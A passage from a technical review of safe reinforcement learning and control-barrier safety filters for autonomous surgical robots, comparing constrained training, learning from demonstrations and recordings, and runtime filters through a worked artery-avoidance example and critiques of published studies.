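SAVED and LS³ search for a safe movement at every step, which makes fast control difficult. A policy network does most of this search during training. Some of the actions it tries will be harmful, so engineers have to choose a training setting where that harm is acceptable.

| Route | Where the mistakes happen | What it assumes |
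|---|---|---|
| Training in simulation | In software | The simulator reproduces every harm that matters, and a policy that is safe there stays safe on the robot |
| Learning only from stored data | Nowhere during training | The recordings cover what the robot will need to do, and something in them separates safe from unsafe |
| Exploring with demonstrations as a guide | In software or on a bench model, but less often | Experts act well, and similar situations call for similar actions |

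Researchers often combine the routes, for example by using demonstrations to guide a policy that learns in a simulator.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to enforce a limit during training is the Lagrangian method. It turns the constrained problem into a contest between the policy π and a multiplier λ:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

J_r is the expected reward, J_c the expected cost and d the permitted cost. The multiplier is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates:

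$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta J_r-\lambda\nabla_\theta J_c\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda(J_c-d)\big)$$

θ stands for the policy's weights, and the two η are step sizes. The first update improves the policy under the current penalty weight λ. The second raises λ when the average cost is over the limit d and lowers it when the cost is under. With d = 0.1 and η_λ = 0.5, an average cost of 0.3 raises λ by 0.1. If the cost then falls to 0.05, λ drops by 0.025. The engineer sets the acceptable amount of harm and the algorithm finds λ, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty weight.

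This fails when d is zero. A count of violations is never negative, so J_c − d is never negative and λ can never fall. A policy that is still exploring sometimes enters the artery's circle, and each entry raises λ.

Slower or more careful updates wouldn't solve the problem, because the correct multiplier has no upper bound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot aims to pass m millimetres outside the 8 mm circle, and each extra millimetre of margin lengthens the path by about 1 mm. Slips take the tip into the circle with probability p = ½e^(−m), and each entry counts as a cost of 1. Widening the margin slightly lowers the expected penalty by λp per millimetre, so the policy keeps widening it until λp = 1. To bring p down to d, the multiplier has to reach 1/d, which is 10 for one entry in ten runs and 1,000 for one in a thousand. No finite multiplier brings p to zero.

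The first update multiplies the cost gradient, including any error in it, by λ. When λ is 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the estimated cost gradient moves the policy as much as a reward gradient of 10. The policy may then stop pursuing the task, and if d is above zero, λ can take many rounds to come down again.

Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning by Constraint-Aware Policy Optimization for Robotic Ultrasound Imaging*, used a multiplier that responds before the policy crosses the limit:

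$$\lambda=\frac{\mu}{\text{room left under the limit}}$$

where μ is a small constant. With μ = 0.01, λ is 0.01 when the remaining room is 1, and 1 when the room is 0.01. The multiplier is still unbounded, but a policy that starts well inside the limit meets a rising price as it gets closer.

One team trained its policy on a physical model of a human upper body, without a simulator. A robot arm pressed an ultrasound probe against the model's back and learned which force gave the clearest picture at each of six places along the spine. The policy started at 0.5 newtons and had a limit of 10 newtons. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded the limit at some of the places, while the constrained method stayed below it and produced spine images of comparable quality. This kind of training is possible because pressing too hard on a physical model can't injure a patient. The team also knew the force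 limit in advance and had a sensor to measure the force, whereas a robot pulling on a gallbladder would normally have neither a known limit nor a force sensor.

### A budget instead of a price

The epigraph form avoids the multiplier altogether. It treats performance as a cost J_perf to keep low, such as path length, and uses a safety value J_safe that is positive if the robot breaks the limit at any point in the run. The problem becomes

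$$\min_{\pi,\,z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max\big\{J_{\text{safe}}(\pi),\ J_{\text{perf}}(\pi)-z\big\}\le 0$$

The variable z is an upper limit on the performance cost. The maximum is zero or less only if the policy is safe and keeps the performance cost within this limit. The name comes from "epigraph", the mathematical term for the region on and above a curve, because z marks a height at or above the performance cost.

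In the artery example, let J_safe be 8 minus the path's closest distance to the centre, in millimetres. With a budget of 42 mm, no safe path exists. The policy that minimises the larger of the two terms takes a 42.7 mm path that passes 7.3 mm from the centre, so the maximum is +0.7. With a budget of 44 mm, the best policy passes 8.4 mm from the centre, and the maximum is −0.4. The smallest budget that brings the maximum down to zero is 43.2 mm, the length of the shortest safe path.

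Training follows the gradient of whichever term is larger, without rescaling it. The violation budget is only subtracted, so it never magnifies the gradient, even when the budget is zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained one policy for all budgets by giving it the budget z as an extra input. While the robot runs, a binary search finds the smallest budget at which the predicted worst safety value is −0.05 or lower. On their scale, this leaves 0.75 mm of clearance beyond the limit. Neural networks make the prediction, so an error can lead the search to a budget that is too tight. The epigraph form removes the runaway multiplier but doesn't guarantee safety.

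### Two operators and six frozen policies

In a study of haptic shared control, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with MADDPG and rMAPPO, two algorithms that subtract penalties from the reward. In the Isaac Lab simulator, a person and a robot had 20 seconds to steer an instrument around an obstacle and back to its path.

Training requires a stand-in for the person. One version was a fixed rule that pulls the instrument along the path like a spring and damper, and the other was a second neural network that learned alongside the robot's policy.

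The team trained policies with the second network to avoid a sphere, then tested them on a cube without retraining. The epigraph policies had no collisions and covered 93% of the route on average, but they took such a wide detour that they were within 1 cm of the reference path in only 3% of the steps, compared with 30% for rMAPPO. The rMAPPO policies covered 96% of the route but were in collision in 1.1% of the steps. MADDPG didn't collide either, but it stalled in front of the obstacle and covered only 60% of the route.

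Results were similar with a hollow, perforated cone as the obstacle. The rMAPPO policies overlapped it in 1.75% of steps and the epigraph policies never did, but no method came within the required 1 cm of the goal.

Six of the trained policies were then tested with two human operators at the force-feedback device. Each policy had ten trials with the sphere, five with each operator.

| Algorithm | Partner during training | Reached the goal | Average time | Steps in collision |
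|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Fixed rule | 10 of 10 | 9.2 s | 1.9% |
| MADDPG | Learning network | 9 of 10 | 13.1 s | 0% |
| rMAPPO | Fixed rule | 10 of 10 | 10.4 s | 2.1% |
| rMAPPO | Learning network | 7 of 10 | 15.0 s | 0.4% |
| Epigraph | Fixed rule | 10 of 10 | 9.1 s | 0% |
| Epigraph | Learning network | 10 of 10 | 11.1 s | 0% |

For all three algorithms, policies trained with the fixed rule were faster with real people than policies trained with another learning network. This is probably because two networks that learn together develop behavior that works only with each other. The rMAPPO policy from such a pair pushed against the operator in 99.7% of the steps in which both applied force.

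The collisions matter more for safety. In simulation, neither penalty-trained policy collided with the sphere when its partner followed the fixed rule. When people replaced the rule, the same policies were in collision about 2% of the time. The epigraph policies had no collisions in either setting, perhaps because their wider detours left room for an unfamiliar partner.

The evidence is limited because each row of the table is based on one trained policy and two people. The team had also used the same two people's movements to tune the force-feedback device.

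### Using demonstrations to steer exploration

Besides being dangerous, exploration can fail to find any reward, because many simulated tasks give one only on success and a policy that moves at random will almost never pick up a needle. In *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Exploration for Task Automation of Surgical Robot*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms in SurRoL, an open simulator compatible with the dVRK. Both scored zero on five of the ten tasks, including picking up a needle and retrieving gauze.

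Their own method, DEX, pays the robot for staying close to what an expert would do:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t-\alpha\,\lVert a_t-a^e_t\rVert\big)\Big]$$

Here a is the robot's action, a^e is the expert's action in the same state, and α, set to 5 in DEX, is the strength of the pull. Earlier methods applied this pull only to the policy. DEX also applies it to the critic, the network that estimates how much reward an action will bring. Critics tend to overestimate the reward from actions they have little data on, and the extra term lowers the estimate for actions that no expert would take.

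The expert isn't available in every state the robot reaches, so DEX estimates the expert's action, a^e. It finds the five most similar states in a sample of the demonstrations and averages the actions taken there, giving closer states more weight.

With 100 demonstrations per task, DEX reached an overall score of 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.87 for the best competing method. The gap was wider on tasks that need two instruments, where DEX scored 0.39 and no competing method exceeded 0.08. DEX's score on the one- and two-instrument tasks together fell from 0.80 with 100 demonstrations to 0.24 with ten.

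Huang and colleagues then ran the simulator-trained policies on a real dVRK, with 20 trials per task.

| Task on the real robot | Imitation only | Earlier guided method | DEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve gauze | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| Pick up a needle | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Move a peg | 0% | 35% | 75% |
| Pass a needle between instruments | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| Keep the camera on a target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

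DEX makes learning faster, but it has no safety limit, and the team did not measure a violation rate. It penalizes the policy for departing from the expert's actions, but a large enough reward can outweigh that penalty. The demonstrations came from programs supplied with SurRoL rather than from surgeons, who would disagree more with one another. In the artery example, if surgeons head for opposite sides of the artery, averaging their actions would send the robot towards it.

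Tsai, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained-Space Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Complex Tasks*, used human demonstrations to limit where a simulated robot could explore. The task was to sew a metal stent to fabric, as in the manufacture of artificial vessel linings. A person made the same stitch ten times with a hand-held suturing device. The team aligned the recordings in time and calculated the average position and the spread at each moment. The robot could explore only within one standard deviation of the average. At each step, it chose among 125 points in that space or stayed where it was, and the simulation restarted if it hit something or left the space.

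The reward favoured short, smooth movements. The learned path was 0.21 m long and changed direction by 22.6 degrees on average, compared with 0.24 m and 27.2 degrees for the best human path. The work was done entirely in the Gazebo simulator, without tissue.

The method treats close agreement between the surgeons' recorded paths as a sign that precision matters, and wide variation as room to improve. That is sensible when all the recordings follow the same route. But if half the surgeons pass 11 mm above the artery and half pass 11 mm below, the permitted space extends from one route to the other and includes the whole artery.

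Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn From Safe Experience*, change the experience the policy learns from. Their method, safe experience reshaping, first learns the shape of the constraint. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the method projects it onto the tangent of the learned boundary, which is the direction that runs along the edge. In its simplest form, the projection is

$$a_{\text{safe}}=a-(a\cdot n)\,n$$

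where n is a vector of length 1 that points into the forbidden region. A 1 mm step that heads towards the artery at 45 degrees becomes a 0.7 mm step along the edge. The policy then trains on these safe steps, so it gets an example of what to do at the boundary instead of only a penalty for crossing it.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on three tasks designed to resemble surgery, including two-dimensional cutting and three-dimensional debris removal. It broke the constraints less often, succeeded more often and learned faster than five other methods, including reward penalties and one related to the Lagrangian method. The projection is only as accurate as the learned boundary. If the network places the artery's edge at 6 mm instead of 8 mm, the method will label steps at 7 mm as safe experience.

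Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that had already combined safe reinforcement learning with formal verification for tissue retraction. Fan and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that existing reinforcement learning for surgical robots ignored safety requirements.

### Learning from recordings alone

An algorithm that learns from stored data avoids trying out actions on patients, but it cannot find out what happens after an action nobody recorded. The recordings therefore have to contain some sign of what is unsafe.

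OSIL, the method of Burnwal and colleagues, uses a small set of recordings marked as undesirable and a large mixed set without labels. Both sets have to show the task done well. A network assigns a cost to every step, and C(τ) is the total for a recording τ. Training picks one undesirable recording N and one mixed recording U, and raises the probability that N is the costlier of the two:

$$P(N\text{ costs more than }U)=\frac{e^{C(N)}}{e^{C(N)}+e^{C(U)}}$$

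Steps that are common in the undesirable set and rare in the mixed one end up with a high cost.

The policy then imitates the mixed set, with an added penalty for its expected cost. The weight of the penalty rises when the policy's actions appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones and falls when they appear to have a lower cost. Burnwal and colleagues derive this weighting from the Lagrangian method, but it depends on the comparison with the recordings rather than on a permitted cost d. The final objective therefore does not tie the policy to a particular limit.

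On six simulated tasks, OSIL performed nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best competing method while maintaining its reward. On one task, its performance worsened gradually as the team cut the undesirable set from 50 recordings to five. This matters for surgery, where serious errors are rare.

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, need no recordings marked as undesirable. They use one set of safe but possibly slow demonstrations, one set of fast but possibly unsafe ones, and a larger unlabelled set. The policy has to behave as much like the fast experts as it can while staying where the safe experts went:

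$$\min_{\pi}\ D(d_\pi\,\Vert\,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{supp}(d_\pi)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_S)$$

The symbols d_π, d_P and d_S describe how often the policy, the fast experts and the safe experts visit each combination of state and action. D measures how different two such patterns are, and supp is the set of combinations that occur at all. The support rule limits where the robot may go but not how often. If cautious surgeons pass the artery at distances from 11 to 20 mm, a policy that copies their average passes at about 15 mm, while DexDICE could take the 11 mm route every time.

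A classifier trained to distinguish the safe set from the unlabelled set estimates which states the safe experts visited. Seo and colleagues set its threshold so that it rejects fewer than 1% of the safe experts' steps.

DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks, each with ten safe and ten fast recordings. A variant of an older method that copies the safe experts' habits met it on 32 but earned less reward. For a test on a real wheeled robot, an operator recorded 114 drives with a joystick. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, and took 16.9 seconds on average. A policy that learned only from the cautious drives took 36 seconds and succeeded eight times. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

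Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal policy would, with high probability, never enter the unsafe region. The proof assumes that the classifier is accurate enough and that every place the safe experts went is safe. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy they train, because that policy draws its actions from a bell-shaped distribution, which gives every action, including unsafe ones, some chance of being chosen. Moving each proposed action back into the estimated safe region reduces the problem but can't always remove it.

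To apply OSIL to surgery, researchers would need recordings of undesirable examples close to the safety limit, which surgeons would probably have to stage. For DexDICE, they would need fast and cautious recordings of the same task that overlap enough for some route to appear in both. Researchers could not ask surgeons to operate on patients in a fast but possibly unsafe way, but ordinary operations vary in speed, and surgeons could sort those recordings by speed afterwards.

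The state would also have to include the hazards the robot must avoid. The wheeled robot measured its distance to obstacles directly with a laser scanner, but no such sensor shows an artery under a layer of fat.

A policy learned from stored data still has to be tested. Both teams measured safety by running their policies dozens of times per task. A surgical team would have to do this on a simulator, a bench model or animal tissue, and would face the same doubts about how well the results carry over to a patient.

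### Why a limit that held in training can fail on the robot

Rigid objects are fairly easy to simulate because their shape, mass and friction change little. Tissue is harder because it stretches unevenly, stiffens as it stretches, swells, bleeds, and stays divided after a cut. DEX transferred from the SurRoL simulator to a real robot, but it handled needles, pegs and gauze rather than tissue. This is evidence that a simulator can reproduce the robot's movements well enough, but it is little evidence that one can reproduce the behavior of tissue.

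The body model that Duan and colleagues used has an average stiffness of 195 newtons per metre, so pressing 15 mm deep takes about 3 newtons. A policy trained in a simulator with this stiffness and a 3-newton limit, but without a force sensor, can learn the limit only as a depth of 15 mm. In scarred tissue three times as stiff, pressing that deep applies about 9 newtons, so a policy that never exceeded the limit in training can exceed it on a patient.

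Optimisation makes such errors worse. If safety lowers the reward, the best policy takes all the risk the limit permits, leaving no margin for error. Suppose the tip's position error at its closest point to the artery follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm in the simulator, and the limit allows the tip to enter the circle in one run out of 100. The policy will learn to aim 0.7 mm outside the circle. If the real robot's cables are worn and the standard deviation is 0.6 mm, the tip will enter the circle in 12 runs out of 100.

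Engineers often vary the simulator's settings between training runs so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions, a technique called domain randomisation. If half the runs have an error of 0.3 mm and the other half, which simulate a worn robot, have 0.6 mm, the policy widens its margin to about 1.2 mm. Nearly all the remaining entries into the forbidden region then happen on the worn robot, at about 2 in 100. The average is still 1 in 100, so the policy satisfies the constraint in training, but the worn robot enters the region twice as often as the engineer intended. A separate limit for each condition would prevent this, but only for the conditions that engineers simulate.

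A simulator also supplies exact positions and distances, which a real robot has to estimate. If the camera places the artery 2 mm too far away, a policy that keeps exactly 8 mm from the estimated position will pass 6 mm from the real one.

The operator can also change, as the two operators' collisions showed. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining constrained training with a safety filter that corrects unsafe commands while the robot is running.

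## How can each movement be checked before the robot makes it?

A policy that stayed within its safety limits in training can still break them on a patient. Engineers can guard against this with a safety filter, a separate program between the policy and the motors. The filter checks each movement from the policy against a set of limits and, if the movement would break one, replaces it with the closest movement that would not. The filter doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so it works whether the movements come from a neural network or a surgeon's hand controls.

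### Boundaries set by hand

Surgical roboticists have long used a simpler check on human operators, called a virtual fixture or active constraint. It is a software boundary that a robot enforces on the person moving it. *Diffusion-based Virtual Fixtures* (2024) traces the idea to Rosenberg's 1993 paper on remotely operated robots. Surgical systems often use fixtures to keep the surgeon out of critical anatomy or to guide the instrument along a path, according to *SlicerROS2* (2025).

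*Robot-Assisted Deep Venous Thrombosis Ultrasound Examination using Virtual Fixture* (2024) divides the work into defining the boundary, measuring the tool's position relative to it, and enforcing it. Because soft tissue moves, the breast surgery system that *SlicerROS2* builds on outlines the tumour with ultrasound and follows it with an electromagnetic tracker, using a needle placed inside the tumour.

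Engineers also set speed limits by hand. The robot in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), which removes part of a kidney, may move at up to 60 mm/s in free space, 5 mm/s near tissue and 2 mm/s while cutting. At 2 mm/s, a human supervisor has about three seconds to react before the tool crosses a 6 mm margin.

A control barrier function limits the tool's speed based on how close it is to danger and which way it is heading. This slows a fast tool before contact, when a boundary that acts only on contact would be too late, and doesn't slow a tool that is moving away from danger, which a fixed speed cap would do.

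### A speed limit that tightens near the artery

In the artery example, the tip must stay at least 8 mm from the artery's centre. Let p be the tip's position, o the centre and D the distance between them. A suitable barrier function is

$$b(p)=\lVert p-o\rVert^2-8^2$$

It is positive outside the forbidden circle, zero on the edge and negative inside. The barrier condition limits how fast b may fall:

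$$\frac{db}{dt}\ge-\gamma\, b$$

The engineer chooses the gain γ. With a gain of 5 per second, b may fall no faster than five times its current value per second. This limit shrinks as the tip approaches the circle, and on the edge b may not fall at all. Even if b always falls as fast as allowed, it follows the curve b(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. A tip that starts outside the circle and always meets the condition therefore stays outside.

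When the tip moves with velocity v, b changes at the rate 2(p − o)·v. This equals −2D times the inward speed w, the part of the velocity that points at the artery's centre. The condition then becomes a speed limit:

$$w\le\frac{\gamma\,(D^2-8^2)}{2D}$$

| Distance from the centre | Inward speed limit | Limit if the predicted velocity may be wrong by 2 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mm | 16.7 mm/s | 14.7 mm/s |
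| 9 mm | 4.7 mm/s | 2.7 mm/s |
| 8 mm | 0 mm/s | −2 mm/s |

The filter uses the condition to correct the policy. If the policy proposes the velocity a_des, the filter solves

$$\min_a\ \lVert a-a_{des}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 2(p-o)\cdot a+\gamma\, b(p)\ge 0$$

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear limits, which a computer can solve in milliseconds. With only one limit, the solution is a short formula that removes the excess inward speed and leaves the rest of the movement unchanged.

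If the tip is 9 mm from the centre and the policy proposes 20 mm/s at 45 degrees to the line towards it, the inward and sideways parts are both 14.1 mm/s. The filter cuts the inward part to 4.7 mm/s and keeps the sideways part, so the tip moves at 14.9 mm/s, mostly around the artery. At the edge, where the filter allows no inward speed, the correction is the same projection that Fan and colleagues used to reshape a policy's training experience.

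Making the smallest change to a proposed movement can still leave the robot stuck. If the policy proposes moving straight towards the artery's centre, the movement has no sideways part for the filter to keep. The filter therefore slows the tip almost to a stop just outside the circle, where it stays for as long as the policy proposes moving forward.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, describe a related fault called chattering, in which the policy keeps commanding movements that would break a limit, the filter keeps blocking them and the robot jerks back and forth. To reduce this, they train the policy with the filter on and penalize each correction in proportion to the square of its size. In simulation and on a small drone, this improved performance and reduced chattering. The filter also prevented violations during training. They warn that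 a policy trained this way may come to depend on the filter, so the filter should stay on after training.

### Brakes and model errors

The safety argument assumes that the robot can obey the speed limit. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) defines a barrier function as valid if, in every state it covers, at least one available command satisfies the condition.

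A large gain can break this requirement. At a gain of 25, the inward speed limit is 83 mm/s when the tip is 12 mm from the centre. If the motors can brake at 200 mm/s², the tip needs 17 mm to stop from that speed, but the edge of the circle is 4 mm away. At a gain of 5, the limit is 16.7 mm/s and the tip can stop within 0.7 mm.

Many surgical filters avoid modelling the motors by sending a safe velocity to the robot's existing speed controller. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) applies this approach to removing early cancers of the digestive tract through an endoscope. The guarantee then holds only if the controller corrects its speed errors faster than the gain allows b to fall. With a gain of 5, an error must shrink by more than 63% every 0.2 seconds.

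Even a well-chosen gain may leave a human supervisor no time to act. When the tip is 14 mm from the artery's centre, a 6 mm margin, a gain of 5 lets it move at up to 24 mm/s. It could be within 1 mm of the edge 0.4 seconds later. If the supervisor is meant to be a second safeguard, the robot also needs a fixed speed cap.

The last column of the table above allows for errors in the predicted velocity. If the real velocity may differ from the predicted one by up to 2 mm/s in any direction, the worst error points straight at the artery, so the filter subtracts 2 mm/s from the inward limit. The limit reaches zero about 8.4 mm from the centre, and at the edge the tip has to retreat at 2 mm/s. This robust barrier condition keeps the tip safe under any error within the bound, but leaves it slightly less space to move in.

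### A filter around learned surgical policies

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, placed a robust filter around learned surgical policies. The name stands for Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy. The team first learned a model of the robot's movement from demonstrations, using a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that predicts how fast the state is changing:

$$\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,a+\varepsilon$$

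Here s is the position and orientation of the instrument's end, a is the commanded velocity, the network supplies f and g, and ε is the model's error. Because a enters the equation linearly, the filter still only has to solve a quadratic program.

The team then compared the model's predictions with recorded movements and kept the largest differences. One bound, E_ṡ, covers the predicted rate of change and the other, E_s, covers the predicted next state. The filter requires

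$$\min_{|y-s|\le E_s}\Big[\nabla b(y)\cdot\big(f(y)+g(y)a\big)-|\nabla b(y)|\,E_{\dot s}+\gamma\, b(y)\Big]\ge 0$$

The barrier condition must hold for every state y close enough to the estimated state, even with the worst error in the rate of change.

SSP enforces this condition for two barriers. The first keeps the instrument's end out of a no-go zone, which is a sphere or a cylinder. The second keeps the state near the demonstrations:

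$$b_T(s)=d^2-\lVert s-s_{near}\rVert^2$$

where s_near is the closest demonstrated state. This barrier is a version of the support rule, but its purpose here is to keep the robot where the learned model is accurate.

Hu and colleagues put the filter around three controllers in the SurRoL simulator: DEX, the demonstration-guided method of Huang and colleagues; a diffusion policy that copies demonstrations; and a conventional controller that follows a reference path. They tested four tasks, such as picking up a needle, with either a spherical or a cylindrical no-go zone, and ran each method 60 times in each of the eight settings. The table gives the range across these settings.

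| Controller | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter | Success without a violation, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEX | 50–98% | 0% | 55–100% |
| Path-following controller | 47–100% | 0–17% | 20–100% |
| Diffusion policy | 58–100% | 0–18% | 12–97% |

The filter greatly reduced collisions, and with DEX there were none in 480 runs. It added less than 3 milliseconds of computation to DEX. But avoiding collisions did not always let the robot complete the task. The diffusion policy picked up the needle in 99% of runs when there was no zone. With a zone and the filter, it did so safely in 12% of runs. It collided in at most 5%, so most runs failed without a collision. Avoiding the zone probably took the policy into states that its demonstrations did not cover.

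The team then moved the learned model and the DEX policy to a real dVRK without changing them. They placed a virtual sphere (40 mm radius) or cylinder (34 mm radius) between the instrument and its target, a needle or a piece of gauze. DEX alone entered the zone in all ten trials, and DEX with the filter never did, although with only ten trials the true collision rate could still be as high as 26%. In a separate demonstration on a lung model, the filtered path-following controller left its cutting path to go round a sphere with a 90 mm radius, then returned to the path.

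In the experiments, the engineers placed every zone by hand as a geometric shape. None of the limits came from surgeons' behaviour or from vessels detected in images, and Hu and colleagues list detecting no-go zones from images as future work. The barrier also covers only the instrument's tip, so in a patient the shaft could press on an artery while the tip stays clear of it.

### Why some filtered runs still collided

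Hu and colleagues prove that if the robot starts in a safe state, the filter keeps it safe, given the learned model and its error bounds. In the worst setting, 18% of the filtered runs still ended in a collision. The theorem rules out collisions when its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in those runs.

The error bounds are one candidate because they are the largest errors in the team's data, and a new run can produce a larger one. Suppose the team had measured 1,000 errors, and a new run of 100 steps draws its errors from the same distribution. The largest of all 1,100 errors is equally likely to fall on any step, so the chance that the new run exceeds the bound is 100 in 1,100, or about 9%. Most such errors would do no harm because they would occur far from the zone, but the theorem holds only if no error can exceed the bound.

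The proof relies on the second barrier for that bound, on the grounds that errors stay small as long as the robot stays close to the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues set the distance limit d to 0.5. Their separate path-following tests used three paths, between 0.30 and 0.75 m long. If the limit is also in metres, it is longer than two of these paths, so a robot could move almost anywhere in the workspace without reaching it. The distance also combines position with orientation, which makes 0.5 hard to interpret.

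A much smaller limit would not have worked either. If the demonstrations run through the middle of a sphere with a 40 mm radius, any safe detour has to go at least 40 mm away from them. With a d of 10 mm, the filter would have no way around the sphere. The limit could be both tight and usable only if the demonstrations included detours.

Large model errors cannot fully explain the collisions. In the filtered runs, the error in the predicted rate of change was between 0.4 and 1.3 for the path-following controller and below 0.07 for the two learned policies. Yet the path-following controller collided in two of the eight settings, while the diffusion policy collided in seven.

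The time between checks may also have contributed, because the barrier condition limits the movement at the instant of each check and the tip keeps moving until the next one. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) attribute the contact their filter allowed to this and to their solver's approximations. In a simulation where an arm had to reach through a shelf-like frame, the filter averaged 16.8 collisions per run, compared with 19.3 for a distance penalty and 44.1 for no avoidance. The test was deliberately hard, since the reference path itself cut into the edges of the frame.

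Hu and colleagues also report the smallest value of b in each run as evidence that the system never crossed its boundaries. But the average of these values was positive for every filtered method, including those that collided. An average over runs can be positive even when one run in six ends inside the zone.

### When the artery is 3 mm from its estimated position

The filter measures distance to the artery's estimated position, so its guarantee applies to the no-go zone around that estimate. If the estimate places the artery 3 mm too far from the approaching instrument, the tip can come 3 mm inside the true no-go zone while b, computed from the estimate, is still zero and indicates no violation.

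If the error in the artery's position can never exceed 3 mm, the engineer can enlarge the radius from 8 to 11 mm, which makes the path 3 mm longer. SSP's robust condition could include the same allowance, because an error in the artery's position affects the distance as much as an equal error in the instrument's. SSP's experiments assumed that the zones were exactly where the engineers had placed them.

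The margin quickly becomes too large if the robot relies only on the camera. A margin equal to Yee and colleagues' median video error would more than double the artery's radius, to 18.7 mm, and half of the errors would still exceed that margin. Scans and trackers can be more accurate, but the robot has to align their coordinates with its own, which introduces another error.

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) account for measurement errors in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*. Their method takes one error bound for the model of motion and another for the model that estimates the state from measurements, then learns a barrier that stays valid within both. They tested it in a driving simulator, where the car relied on camera images. In surgery, the measurement error bound would have to hold even when blood or smoke covers the vessel, so measuring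 it on clear images would not be enough.

### Keeping the instrument in view

Barrier functions also suit limits that surgeons break briefly without harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC*, used one to move the endoscope so that the instrument stays in the picture. If s is the instrument's position in the image, s_c the centre of the view and r its radius, the barrier is

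$$h(s)=r^2-\lVert s-s_c\rVert^2$$

The sign is the reverse of the artery's because the instrument has to stay inside the circle. The controller plans ten discrete steps ahead, so its condition compares h at one step with h at the next, and h may lose at most half of its value per step.

Joint friction and bending instruments make the image move differently from the prediction. The team therefore used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that learns from earlier errors to predict the next error and how uncertain that prediction is. The controller corrects for the predicted error and shrinks the safe radius from r to r − βσ, where σ is the uncertainty and a larger β gives a wider safety margin. If r were 400 pixels, σ were 10 pixels and β were 2, the instrument would have to stay within 380 pixels of the centre.

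In simulations with deliberate errors in the description of the arm, the instrument was in view 62% of the time without a visibility limit, 98.97% with the plain barrier and 99.98% with the cautious one. The cautious barrier also cut the tracking error by about three quarters.

The team then ran the cautious controller on the Toumai, a commercial surgical robot, using three balls sewn to a surgical drape as stand-ins for lymph nodes. The target stayed in view 99.92% of the time over the whole sequence. On the first part of the task, a controller that constantly re-centred the picture kept the target in view 100% of the time, but it made the image jitter and moved the camera about twenty times as much, by the team's measure of total motion. The cautious controller moved the camera less because it kept it still until the target neared the edge of the view.

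At 99.92% visibility, the target would be out of view for about half a second in a ten-minute procedure. A surgeon can tolerate that for a camera, but the same rate would be unacceptable for contact with an artery. The method's probabilistic guarantee assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so an engineer who used it to limit contact with an artery would need far more data on rare large errors.

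### Learning the barrier from demonstrations

Every barrier so far has been a formula that an engineer wrote. Robey and colleagues instead learn the function from expert recordings. They look for the smoothest function h that meets three requirements:

1. h is clearly positive at states the experts visited, apart from those near the edge of the data.
2. h is clearly negative in a thin layer surrounding the data.
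3. At each recorded state, the expert's own action satisfies the barrier condition.

The second requirement makes up for the lack of recorded violations, because the computer can generate points in the surrounding layer without anyone visiting them. The third uses the recording as proof that a safe action exists. A function that is positive at recorded points could still fail the requirements between them, so Robey and colleagues prove that the barrier is valid if the data are dense enough for how quickly h can change from place to place.

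The method can require a lot of data, because the number of points needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Covering a 40 mm region at a spacing of 2 mm takes about 400 points in a plane, 8,000 in three dimensions and 64 million in six, as when position and orientation both matter. Expert recordings reduce the number of points needed because they concentrate on the part of the space that the task uses.

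The demonstrations should also show experts moving away from the unsafe region, because the barrier condition is easiest to satisfy where the recorded action points away from danger. A surgeon who always passes an artery at a comfortable distance provides few examples of this. The recovery manoeuvres in the pig gallbladder recordings are closer to what is needed.

In a two-dimensional test, Robey and colleagues learned a safe set from recordings that followed rings around a central point. The set was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of 0.40, although the true safe region was far larger and included the centre. The guarantee held in the ring, and some paths that started well outside it also converged to it.

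The team proposes a way to stop excluding such a centre. If the enclosed region is safe, the robot has to cross the ring to reach danger, so the ring can keep the robot safe without anyone marking the centre as unsafe. This would be dangerous in the artery example, because the region that surgeons enclose by passing on both sides contains the artery. The data alone cannot distinguish a safe centre from a vessel that everyone avoided.

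The method also assumes a known model of the robot's motion and a data region that lies entirely within the truly safe set. Safe recordings alone cannot determine how far that region may extend around each recorded point, which is the same problem as setting the support rule's tolerance. The barrier gives the robot a way to stay inside the region, but the region's safety must be established separately.

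### When no movement satisfies every limit

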